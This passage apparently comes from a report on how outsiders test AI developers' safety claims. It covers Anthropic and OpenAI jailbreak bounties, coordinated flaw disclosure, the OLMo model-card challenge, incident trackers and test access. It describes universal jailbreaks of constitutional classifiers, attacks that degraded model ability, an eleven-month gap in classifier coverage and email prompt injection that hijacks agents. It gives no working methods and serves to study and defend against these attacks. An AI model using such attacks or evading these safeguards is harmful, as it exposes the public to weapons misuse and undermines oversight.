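The public challenge showed that the earlier result didn't carry over to a new version of the system and a new crowd, though it didn't prove that result wrong, because the earlier test was of a different system. Total effort was similar in both tests, so it can't explain much of the difference. But almost everything else changed at once, so it's impossible to say how much the larger crowd, the new classifiers, or the different questions mattered.

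Anthropic pointed out that its challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Both are fair reasons not to treat the successful attacks as a forecast of real misuse. Neither makes the absence of a winner in the prototype test strong evidence about later systems.

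The total number of hours is a particularly poor guide because it doesn't show how many participants persisted past 30 or 40 hours, which a reader would want to know when judging a bounty that nobody won. The four successful participants averaged an estimated 50 hours each. The average across all participants was about 16 hours in the prototype test (3,000 hours among 183 people) and about 11 hours in the public challenge, though a few people in the public challenge kept going for much longer.

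The result also depended on the contest's length and on what counted as a success. If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have had another null result, this time with hundreds of participants. If it had counted only jailbreaks that fully met its definition of "universal", as its original top prize did, the headline result would have left out three of the four successes.

### What Anthropic found and changed

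In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another invite-only round, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said it limited entry so it could give participants timely feedback. When that round ended, participants moved on to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums. Such reports could count against its claim that universal jailbreaks would rarely be available.

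An average of more than 100 researchers a month took part in the standing programme between May 2025 and February 2026. They and other outside testers found jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had fixed all but the most recent, which it was still working on. It said it knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak in that time, and it kept its claim that highly effective ones were rare. The bounty therefore led to fixes to the safeguard and helped prompt a small correction to the text, an admission that fixes were slower than Anthropic had hoped.

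Anthropic also argued that a jailbreak can succeed and still be of little use. In one trial it split 24 novices into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a guarded model and a jailbreak developed by an expert. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only the internet, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. This is useful evidence about that jailbreak, but the groups were small, and Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks are equally weak.

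The evidence from the public challenge is more mixed than Anthropic suggested when it wrote that the unguarded model's answers consistently scored much higher than the jailbroken ones. They did on seven of the eight questions, but on the other, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded model's averaged 4.4. Anthropic also noted that participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed, so their scores probably understate what a determined attacker could get.

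In 2026, Anthropic described a new generation of classifiers, after further testing had shown that the old ones were vulnerable to two broad kinds of attack. Some of those attacks also cut the model's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to as low as 32%. But the damage varied, which concerned Anthropic because it suggested that attackers could develop methods that preserved more of the model's ability.

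Anthropic traced part of the weakness to the old system checking a user's question and the model's answer separately. The new system checks them together, a change that by itself cut successful attacks by people by more than half but increased computation by 50%. To reduce this, Anthropic added a lightweight first check that uses signals from inside the model and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The complete system added about 1% to computation and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use.

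Human testers then spent more than 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. This looks like progress, especially since the new system is also much less likely to refuse harmless requests. But the failure to find a universal jailbreak applies to only one version, and the testing involved less than half the effort that went into the public challenge.

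It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the bounties. Anthropic attributed the discoveries to "additional adversarial testing" without saying who did it. Government testers in the United States and Britain also found universal jailbreaks that led to improvements, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded from Anthropic's August 2026 report that UK AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

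Anthropic wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. That would probably make the safeguards stronger. But staff can't replace outsiders as a check on what the company publishes, and if the company no longer needed the bounty to find jailbreaks, it would have less reason to keep paying for it.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI has run a similar series, but its announcements don't include results. *Agent bio bug bounty* (July 2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. The winner had to use a single prompt in a fresh chat to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. Entrants had to describe their experience and submit a 150-word plan, and OpenAI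 also invited testers from a trusted list.

That September, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept almost the same rules but also required the jailbreak to avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the series into a standing private programme and doubled the prize.

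| Announced | Model | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex Desktop app only | Five | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onwards, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | Not stated | $50,000 |

None of the four announcements says how many people took part in any round, how long they spent, whether anyone won or what OpenAI fixed. The July 2026 announcement would have been a natural place to report on the earlier rounds. The larger prize doesn't show whether anyone had won, because OpenAI might have raised it to attract stronger attackers after nobody won, or to get more winners after some people did.

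This record contains no publicly documented correction, at any level, that resulted from OpenAI's bounties, though they may have led to many fixes in private. Britain's AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 through test access rather than a bounty.

### What a bounty leaves out

Both companies have fairly good reasons to keep these programmes narrow. A fixed list of questions makes entries comparable, and biological weapons are among the worst things a model could help with. But a result for GPT-5.5 in one desktop app doesn't show how the same model behaves in ChatGPT. And OpenAI's main prize required one prompt that worked on every question, while a real attacker could use a different prompt for each question.

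In a bounty on OLMo, an open model, participants looked for failures that contradicted the model's documentation, which is closer to paying people to refute a published claim. The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes pay for breaking a filter, so nobody can win by showing that the threat model is wrong, that a test was too easy or that the risk report left out a group of users.

OpenAI's form of secrecy is harder to justify. In the three rounds it announced between July 2025 and April 2026, its non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Nobody should publish a working method for getting weapons advice before the developer has fixed it, and perhaps not afterwards. But publishing the number of participants, the hours they spent and whether anyone won wouldn't help an attacker much. Anthropic published all three for its 2025 challenge and named the winners.

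Anthropic's claim about how rarely universal jailbreaks would be available covers only publicly known ones, meaning those that an ordinary internet search can readily find. Researchers who report a universal jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement keep it out of public view, so their success can't refute the claim, even if the jailbreak works for months before Anthropic fixes it. The bounty still provides relevant evidence about whether the classifiers can be broken.

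The companies also decide what counts as a win. OpenAI reserves the right to make smaller awards for partial success "at our discretion", so a researcher who gets four of five answers can't know in advance how much OpenAI will pay. Companies can also use their discretion to pay more than they promised. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for its public challenge, then chose to pay another $25,000 to the two successful participants who had won neither prize. But researchers sign away the right to show the evidence to anyone else, even if they disagree with a company's decision.

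A disagreement over Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, shows why it matters who judges a claimed jailbreak. A researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and decided that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a claim about its own product.

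Clearer grading rules would help, and Anthropic has drafted some for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. It gives each jailbreak a level from 0 to 4 based on four things: how much it gives attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. Anthropic can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it, which helps keep it from playing down a finding.

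On the last of those measures, the draft gives a score of zero to a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, because a secret method threatens fewer people. But a researcher who responsibly keeps a jailbreak confidential can receive a lower severity score than one who posts the same jailbreak online. If companies use such scores to decide what to fix first or what to tell governments, they should also record how serious the jailbreak would be if it leaked.

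Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for these hacking jailbreaks after it re-released Fable 5. It had suspended distribution because of US export controls, which the government lifted on June 30, 2026, after 19 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The models returned with extra restrictions to address the government's concerns. A government could therefore change whether a model was available at all, but the published accounts of the bounties describe no case in which a participant did so.

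A bounty could in principle have that effect. Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change to its classifiers, so a bad result could delay the change. But its description doesn't include a result that would stop deployment, and without one the company can treat every jailbreak as a flaw to fix rather than a reason not to deploy.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

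While bounty participants were attacking Anthropic's classifiers, people working for outside vendors were using Claude without those safeguards. The vendors supply Anthropic with human feedback, for instance by having people talk with its models and rate the answers. The classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on these feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the problem in its August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web describes in detail.

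The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the system kept no record of exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on ai.rud.is, calls this a serious incident whatever the outcome, because the failure also stopped the logging that would have revealed it. The vendors had vetted the workers, but Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

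Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reassurance depends on the same assumption as its original safety claim, that an attacker needs help over a long period.

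The published accounts of the gap don't identify who found it. An outsider warned Anthropic about the same platforms in April 2026, the month the gap ended. The tip concerned a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained that problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the tip to the discovery of the missing classifiers.

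The bounty's participants almost certainly couldn't have found the gap. They had to use approved accounts, where the classifiers were running, could attack only the eight set questions, and had no permission to explore the contractor platforms. A contractor might have noticed Claude answering a request that should have been blocked, but Claude also refuses many dangerous requests on its own, so the missing classifiers would have been easy to overlook. A contractor who did notice wouldn't have had a jailbreak to submit, because there were no classifiers to defeat.

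Anthropic's own checks missed it too. In a February 2026 report, the company described regularly sending the same prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the classifiers blocked the same things on each. It didn't mention the feedback platforms. The report also listed the users whom Anthropic had exempted from the classifiers: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and "a few hundred" others. The list left out the contractors, one of the largest groups with unfiltered access, because Anthropic hadn't considered their platforms a source of risk.

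The gap doesn't strictly refute the claim about publicly known jailbreaks, since most people couldn't reach the platforms. But Anthropic had said in 2025 that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful questions, it would consider that worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. For anyone working on the feedback platforms, the protection was missing for eleven months straight.

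After the gap was found, Anthropic changed its assessment of the biological risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". None of its published bounty results had led it to change a declared risk level. But this revision counts as a correction by outsiders only if it turns out that one of them found the gap. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. Under the bounty terms it described in February, it wouldn't pay anyone for finding one.

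## Flaw reports, disclosure rules and public trackers

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw, such as a hole in a web browser, tells the developer privately and can publish the details later on an agreed or announced timetable, even if the developer hasn't fixed the flaw by then. The researcher needs no invitation and doesn't have to sign anything, so the company can ask for more time but can't keep the finding secret. For anyone trying to refute a safety claim, that is a big advantage over the safeguard bounties. AI companies have adopted the practice, but mostly for ordinary security bugs, and a finding that contradicts a safety claim often isn't one.

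### What AI borrowed from software

Software companies and researchers worked out the routine for reporting bugs over about three decades. The finder sends the company a private report with steps for reproducing the bug. If the company doesn't answer, or the bug affects many companies, the finder can turn to a coordination centre, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts the companies and helps them agree on a disclosure date. The bug also gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, so that everyone can tell which bug a warning or patch refers to. The best-known deadline for disclosure is the 90 days set by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for bugs in both Google's and other companies' software.

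Without a deadline, a company could acknowledge a report and leave the flaw unfixed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. A well-run company can meet a 90-day deadline fairly comfortably. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, Google's Chrome team took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders between 2020 and 2023, and 44 days in 2025. Governments now rely on disclosure too. US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to adopt coordinated disclosure.

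### Where AI flaws don't fit

Many AI failures involve no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented, which harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts. Researchers therefore often use the broader word "flaw", which covers any behaviour that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other unwanted effects. A published safety claim seems to count as such a policy.

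Most companies' reporting rules are narrower. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no way for outsiders to report a vulnerability. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

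| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own intellectual property. They are much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaks and false answers. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded some issues because it couldn't fix them directly, and Meta excluded some because nobody could reproduce them consistently. These rules are sensible for a security team deciding which reports to pay for, but a jailbreak that the company can't fix is also about the best evidence an outsider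 could have against a claim that a safeguard works.

Flaws in language models are hard to remove completely, which makes fixes hard to confirm even when a company accepts the report. A browser patch usually closes the hole, and anyone can check the new version. A language model might give a dangerous answer to the same prompt once in 50 tries, and retraining might reduce that to once in 500. Users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, so a finder who repeats the prompt and gets a refusal may not know whether the company fixed anything.

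It also makes a deadline harder to justify. After 90 days, the finder of a browser bug can publish the details, and users can protect themselves by installing the patch. But publishing a working jailbreak for weapons advice might help attackers for years. The finder could instead publish the failure and its frequency at the deadline and withhold the method. That would be enough to challenge many safety claims, although readers would have to trust the finder unless a coordination centre had confirmed the result.

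AI flaws also tend to affect several developers at once. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how someone who can observe the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can guess the topic of their conversation. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. The researchers had no AI coordination centre to turn to, so Microsoft's security team, whose own products were affected, helped them reach the other companies.

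This was a success for disclosure because an outside finding changed at least four companies' systems, and the public learned which ones. A second case went less well. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) showed that malicious emails could hijack AI agents that read people's mail, and the researchers told 67 vendors. All four makers of agent frameworks acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 makers of email apps did. The reports received 16 CVE numbers. These public identifiers make flaws easier to discuss but don't by themselves get them fixed, and the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out.

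In a few cases, the evidence itself makes a flaw hard to report. A researcher who shows that an image model produces sexual images of children, for example, may break the law by keeping or sending the proof. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in their 2026 survey, and only one offered guidance on what to do in this situation.

### A standard report and somewhere to send it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version of the software routine for general-purpose AI. Its 34 authors included people from Google, Microsoft, the AI platform Hugging Face and the two largest bounty platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, so the proposal didn't come only from critics. In a talk with the same title, Longpre said that people who find a flaw tend to tell nobody, email one company, or post it on social media before somebody else does.

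The proposal starts with a standard flaw report, a structured account of a failure that goes to those who can fix it. According to Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, it contains:

- the system involved and the relevant times
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is
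- for flaws in a model's output, statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad result

The last item matters most for refuting a claim. If a developer says its filter blocks 99.7% of dangerous requests, one request getting through doesn't contradict the claim, but a report showing that 40 of 1,000 got through does, provided the outsider's requests resemble the ones behind the developer's figure. The developer may well reply that they don't, and if it has kept its test prompts private, the outsider can't show otherwise.

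Developers would offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules. Researchers would have to avoid harming real users and systems, respect privacy, test only systems that the developer has declared in scope, and give the developer a chance to fix a flaw before publishing it. A company could take legal action only if it had evidence that a researcher had broken the rules, so researchers wouldn't have to prove their good intentions. The weak point is the scope rule, because a company that declares jailbreaks out of scope could leave the people who test its safeguards without protection.

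The authors also want each developer to run a proper disclosure programme. It should let people report anonymously, keep them informed while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw, and cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Many companies offered only an email address, which can't do much of this.

The most ambitious part is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and would inform the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle companies' requests for more time. This would help outsiders a good deal, because neither the company whose claim is in doubt nor the researcher hoping for attention would choose the date alone. However, the centre could not compel a company to fix anything,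 and it would have to decide how dangerous a flaw is when the best evidence might belong to the developer.

*FLARE-AI*, the 2026 follow-up, provides only the centre's routing function. Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors built the open-source online form after consulting 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Users state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form then shows only the relevant questions, of which as few as six are compulsory. Users can download the completed report or send it to dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once.

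The survey behind the form shows why this might help. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, and the one from MITRE, a nonprofit that tracks attacks on AI systems, had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The survey also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. But the service does not keep reports centrally, and it leaves the publication date to the reporter, so nobody is responsible for following up when a company ignores a report.

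### What developers have adopted

Developers have made the most progress in setting up reporting channels. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 26, 2026, for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, such as agents that leak data or carry out forbidden actions. This is close to the broader scope that the 2025 proposal asked for, but OpenAI made a large exception by excluding jailbreaks. Anyone who reports a kind of harmful agent action that OpenAI doesn't list must show "plausible and material harm". This requirement keeps out trivial complaints, but it could also exclude early evidence that a safety claim is wrong.

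Anthropic uses HackerOne for security reports and accepts them anonymously. In a version of its policy published there, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers but invited people to email them to a special address. Its account of its voluntary commitments gave a different address for the same kind of report. Google has a separate channel for reporting abuse of its AI products, and its vulnerability programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that it defines. Google is also one of only two recipients in the 2026 survey that ask whether the reporter has gone public or plans to. Report handlers consider this information essential for deciding what to deal with first.

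The largest developers now have channels for reporting many kinds of flaws, but often not the kind that bears most directly on their claims about safeguards. Protection for researchers has improved more slowly.

The main call for protecting outside researchers came in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and others. It asked companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical one is easy to underrate, because a company rarely sues a researcher but can close an account in seconds, perhaps automatically, and the research then stops. The paper's most important condition was that companies should not judge researchers' good faith "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to do at the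 time.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The brief argues that leading companies' terms of service in effect threatened safety researchers with bans or legal action. The terms did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to study national security threats, for instance. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

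A more usable result came on January 20, 2026, when HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers and gives them a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, and only while its programme is active. CyberScoop reports that Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, described the safe harbour as building on a US Justice Department decision not to prosecute good-faith security research. Cohen also co-wrote the 2025 proposal, which had 34 authors, so the campaign probably had some influence.

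A standard text helps only where companies adopt it, and the problem of company discretion remains. In the version of its policy quoted above, Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, although it said it would generally presume good faith if the researcher followed the rules. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, 67% of those that mentioned AI included some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. But many of the same policies exclude jailbreaks, and a clause written for security testing may not protect someone testing a safety claim.

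Outside pressure on this point is also fairly weak. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) began scoring companies on bug bounties, disclosure policies and safe harbours. But the safe-harbour criterion is whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, so a company could presumably get credit for disclosing an unfriendly policy.

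### Paying hackers to correct a model card

The closest anyone has come to inviting the public to refute an AI developer's written claims was an exercise in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Participants could win money by showing that the model card for OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, needed changing. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers deliberately wrote lofty claims, announced that the hackers would fail to find flaws, and gave them two days to try.

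McGregor and colleagues, who helped run the exercise, report that 495 people took part and submitted 200 flaw reports. Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged each report by three criteria:

- significance: whether the problem matters
- evidence: whether the data support it
- consistency: whether it violates the documentation

Under the third criterion, a participant didn't need to produce anything dangerous, only something the model card had ruled out or failed to warn about. The model card had to state what OLMo was meant to do as well as its test scores, because a score alone is not a promise that anyone can hold the developer to.

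The judges did the easiest checks first and sent most reports back at that stage because the flaw was too minor. Usually the participant had shown one alarming answer of a kind that everyone already knew was possible. The judges wanted evidence of a systematic failure, since a probabilistic model will sometimes fail without contradicting its documentation. The system logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't report only the failures.

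This was a hard standard for people used to proving a bug with one example, and the judges changed the rules during the first day. They introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, so at the end of the day the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks. Both the original standard and the later restriction frustrated one security engineer, who still went on to win $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The episode supports both offering small payments to keep newcomers going and settling the rules in advance.

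The organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. That payout was about a seventh of what Anthropic paid in its 2025 public challenge. The organisers published the payments but not the number of successful reports. If every award except the bonus was $50 or $500, between about 20 and 110 of the 200 reports earned money.

The clearest correction came from a policy researcher. The model card seemed to approve OLMo for all common uses, including legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the judges changed the card to exclude that use. Another Allen Institute document, which participants hadn't seen, already excluded it. The reports also led the organisers to discover that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it only prompted OLMo to refuse,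 which didn't guarantee a refusal. Nobody had told the participants how the connection worked.

By the end of the two days, all the confirmed corrections were to the text. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and its filter. A fair objection to corrections that only add a forbidden use is that the model still gives bad legal advice, and the developer has only stopped promising otherwise. The new wording still helps people who read it, since a lawyer who relied on the old model card might have got into trouble in court. McGregor and colleagues discuss an alternative in which developers list the uses they have shown to be safe and treat all others as unapproved. Critics would then have far fewer claims to attack, but each would come with evidence.

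The exercise shows that outsiders can correct documentation quickly and cheaply when the developer wants them to. It is weaker evidence about how a commercial developer would behave, because the organisers had written claims that they expected to be refuted, and the Allen Institute lost little when they were. A company whose customers or regulators rely on a claim would have much more reason to dismiss a report as insignificant. It would also need judges with the relevant expertise. The DEF CON panel could call on legal experts, and McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

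### What public trackers record

Public trackers could in principle keep a record of failures that companies would rather forget. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose editors compile AI failures from news reports and submissions, review each entry and label the kind of harm. The court papers with invented cases, for example, are incidents 541 and 623. Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents from the database, covering the years through 2024.

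The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects cases from users and sorts them into security, ethics and performance. It can include weaknesses that haven't yet hurt anyone. This makes it more useful than a list of real incidents for testing safety claims about rare disasters, because an incident list would include a disaster only after it had happened.

The table compares these two with other systems that accept reports about any company's AI, based on the 2026 survey by Longpre and colleagues.

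| System | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports with affected parties | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | No | Yes | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two public databases publish the reports they receive but had no process for passing them to the companies concerned, while MITRE's system had such a process but no way to publish reports. Of the surveyed systems that accept reports about any company's AI, only the CERT centre offered anonymity, coordination and publication together, and its form is for security vulnerabilities. An outsider with evidence against a safety claim may therefore have to choose between a public tracker and a channel that reaches the developer.

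Neither database can require a developer to answer an entry. The survey compared the forms on nearly 30 kinds of information, including steps taken or recommended to reduce the risk, but had no category for the developer's reply or for whether a fix worked. A reader can therefore learn that a model failed but often not whether it still does. *FLARE-AI* lets recipients send status updates to the reporter and the coordinators, which could fill this gap if developers use it.

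Another obstacle is that public incidents and company disclosure policies tend to concern different problems. Piao and colleagues linked 320 of the incidents to companies in their study. Most public incidents involved unsafe content, while the companies' disclosure policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The failures that the public notices are therefore often ones that companies have told researchers not to report as vulnerabilities.

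A tracker run by the developer could solve the problem of who must answer, since the company would be responsible for both the flaw and the list. But developers publish little from their current programmes that would help readers track challenges to safety claims. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but readers can't tell from that total which safety claims, if any, the reports affected. The organisers of the OLMo exercise published every change they made to the model card, so anyone can compare the old and new wording. A commercial developer could do the same for its system cards without revealing any jailbreaks. Each entry would need only the original claim, the date of the challenge, the developer's answer and the new wording.

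### Too many reports

Anyone can use an open reporting channel, including people who let a chatbot write their reports. Curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on a huge number of devices, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 because of such reports. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that curl's small team had received seven submissions within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year. Even a modest number of reports can burden a small team, because somebody has to read each one closely enough to be sure it's wrong. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that from February people could still report bugs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but without payment.

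Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, had already tried milder measures. When a form required people to say whether they had used AI, a few said they had, but then people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Piao and colleagues found two AI companies that require researchers to disclose AI use in their reports. Curl's experience suggests that the companies shouldn't expect much from this rule.

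Rejecting every machine-written report would be a mistake, though. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. *SoK* also found that when a report named an AI system as the finder, Chrome's developers fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days, faster than for outside reports in general. The speed may partly reflect who sent the reports, since a capable team with a good tool is likely to send a clear one. The same review found that only 5 to 26% of reports sent to maintainers in bulk led to fixes, and that this share was already low before language models. Poor targeting seems to be an older problem that AI has made much easier to cause.

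Ending payments removes the main incentive to submit worthless reports, but it also removes an incentive to look for real flaws. A reputation system is more selective. Bugcrowd gives people with a record of good reports access to more programmes, and McGregor and colleagues recommend using such records to filter submissions. This disadvantages newcomers and anyone who has to stay anonymous, such as an employee of the company. A strict filter might also have excluded someone like the policy researcher who got OLMo's model card changed, who was not a typical bug hunter.

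AI developers can often test a reported flaw in a model's answers by machine, which curl's volunteers mostly can't do with the reports they receive. If a report includes the prompts, the model version and a claimed failure rate, the developer can rerun the prompts a few hundred times before anyone reads the argument, and set the report aside for now if the failures don't recur. At DEF CON the judges found several submissions whose arguments didn't match the logged data, and an automatic check could have caught some of those. Researchers consulted about *FLARE-AI* also suggested grouping reports by meaning, so that staff would receive a hundred slightly different versions of one jailbreak as one case. Neither method would help much with reports that criticise the developer's reasoning, which will still need a knowledgeable reader.

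*FLARE-AI*'s convenient routing could worsen the flood of worthless reports, because someone with a chatbot and no evidence could send the same report to dozens of companies at once. Its creators acknowledge that people could abuse the service if it lacks proper access controls. A coordination centre that checked each report once for all the companies would avoid most of the wasted effort. It would need money and expert staff, and it would be checking claims made by the same developers who have the most to gain from faster checking.

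## Test access for outside researchers and government institutes

Anyone can send a flaw report, but most people who send one have used only the public product, which isn't enough to test some claims. If a developer says that a model couldn't help build a weapon even without its safeguards, an outsider needs a version without safeguards to check that claim. Developers therefore give some researchers and government institutes structured access, meaning controlled use of a model or its data without receiving a copy. These testers see more than the public does, often before release. In return, they usually sign an agreement, and the developer decides how much they see.

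### What each level of access can refute

Each level of access suits a different kind of claim.

| Access | What the tester can do | A claim it could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send prompts and read the answers | The product blocks this kind of request |
| Safeguards off | Use a version without filters or trained refusals | The model lacks this dangerous ability |
| Visible reasoning | Read the working that the model writes before it answers | Good test results show how the model normally behaves |
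| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Training has removed this ability |
| Model internals | Examine or change the numbers inside the model as it runs | The model takes no account of a user's politics |

Ordinary use, which researchers call black-box access, is enough to break a safeguard. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this access, because it shows how the system would behave in practice and carries less risk than stronger forms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need much more. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so black-box testers can find failures but can't rule them out. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

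Turning safeguards off lets testers measure what a model could do if the safeguards failed, but turning off only some of them may not be enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's biology knowledge with content filters disabled. The model itself still refused so many requests in one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from those tasks. The British and American government institutes also received a version that refused less.

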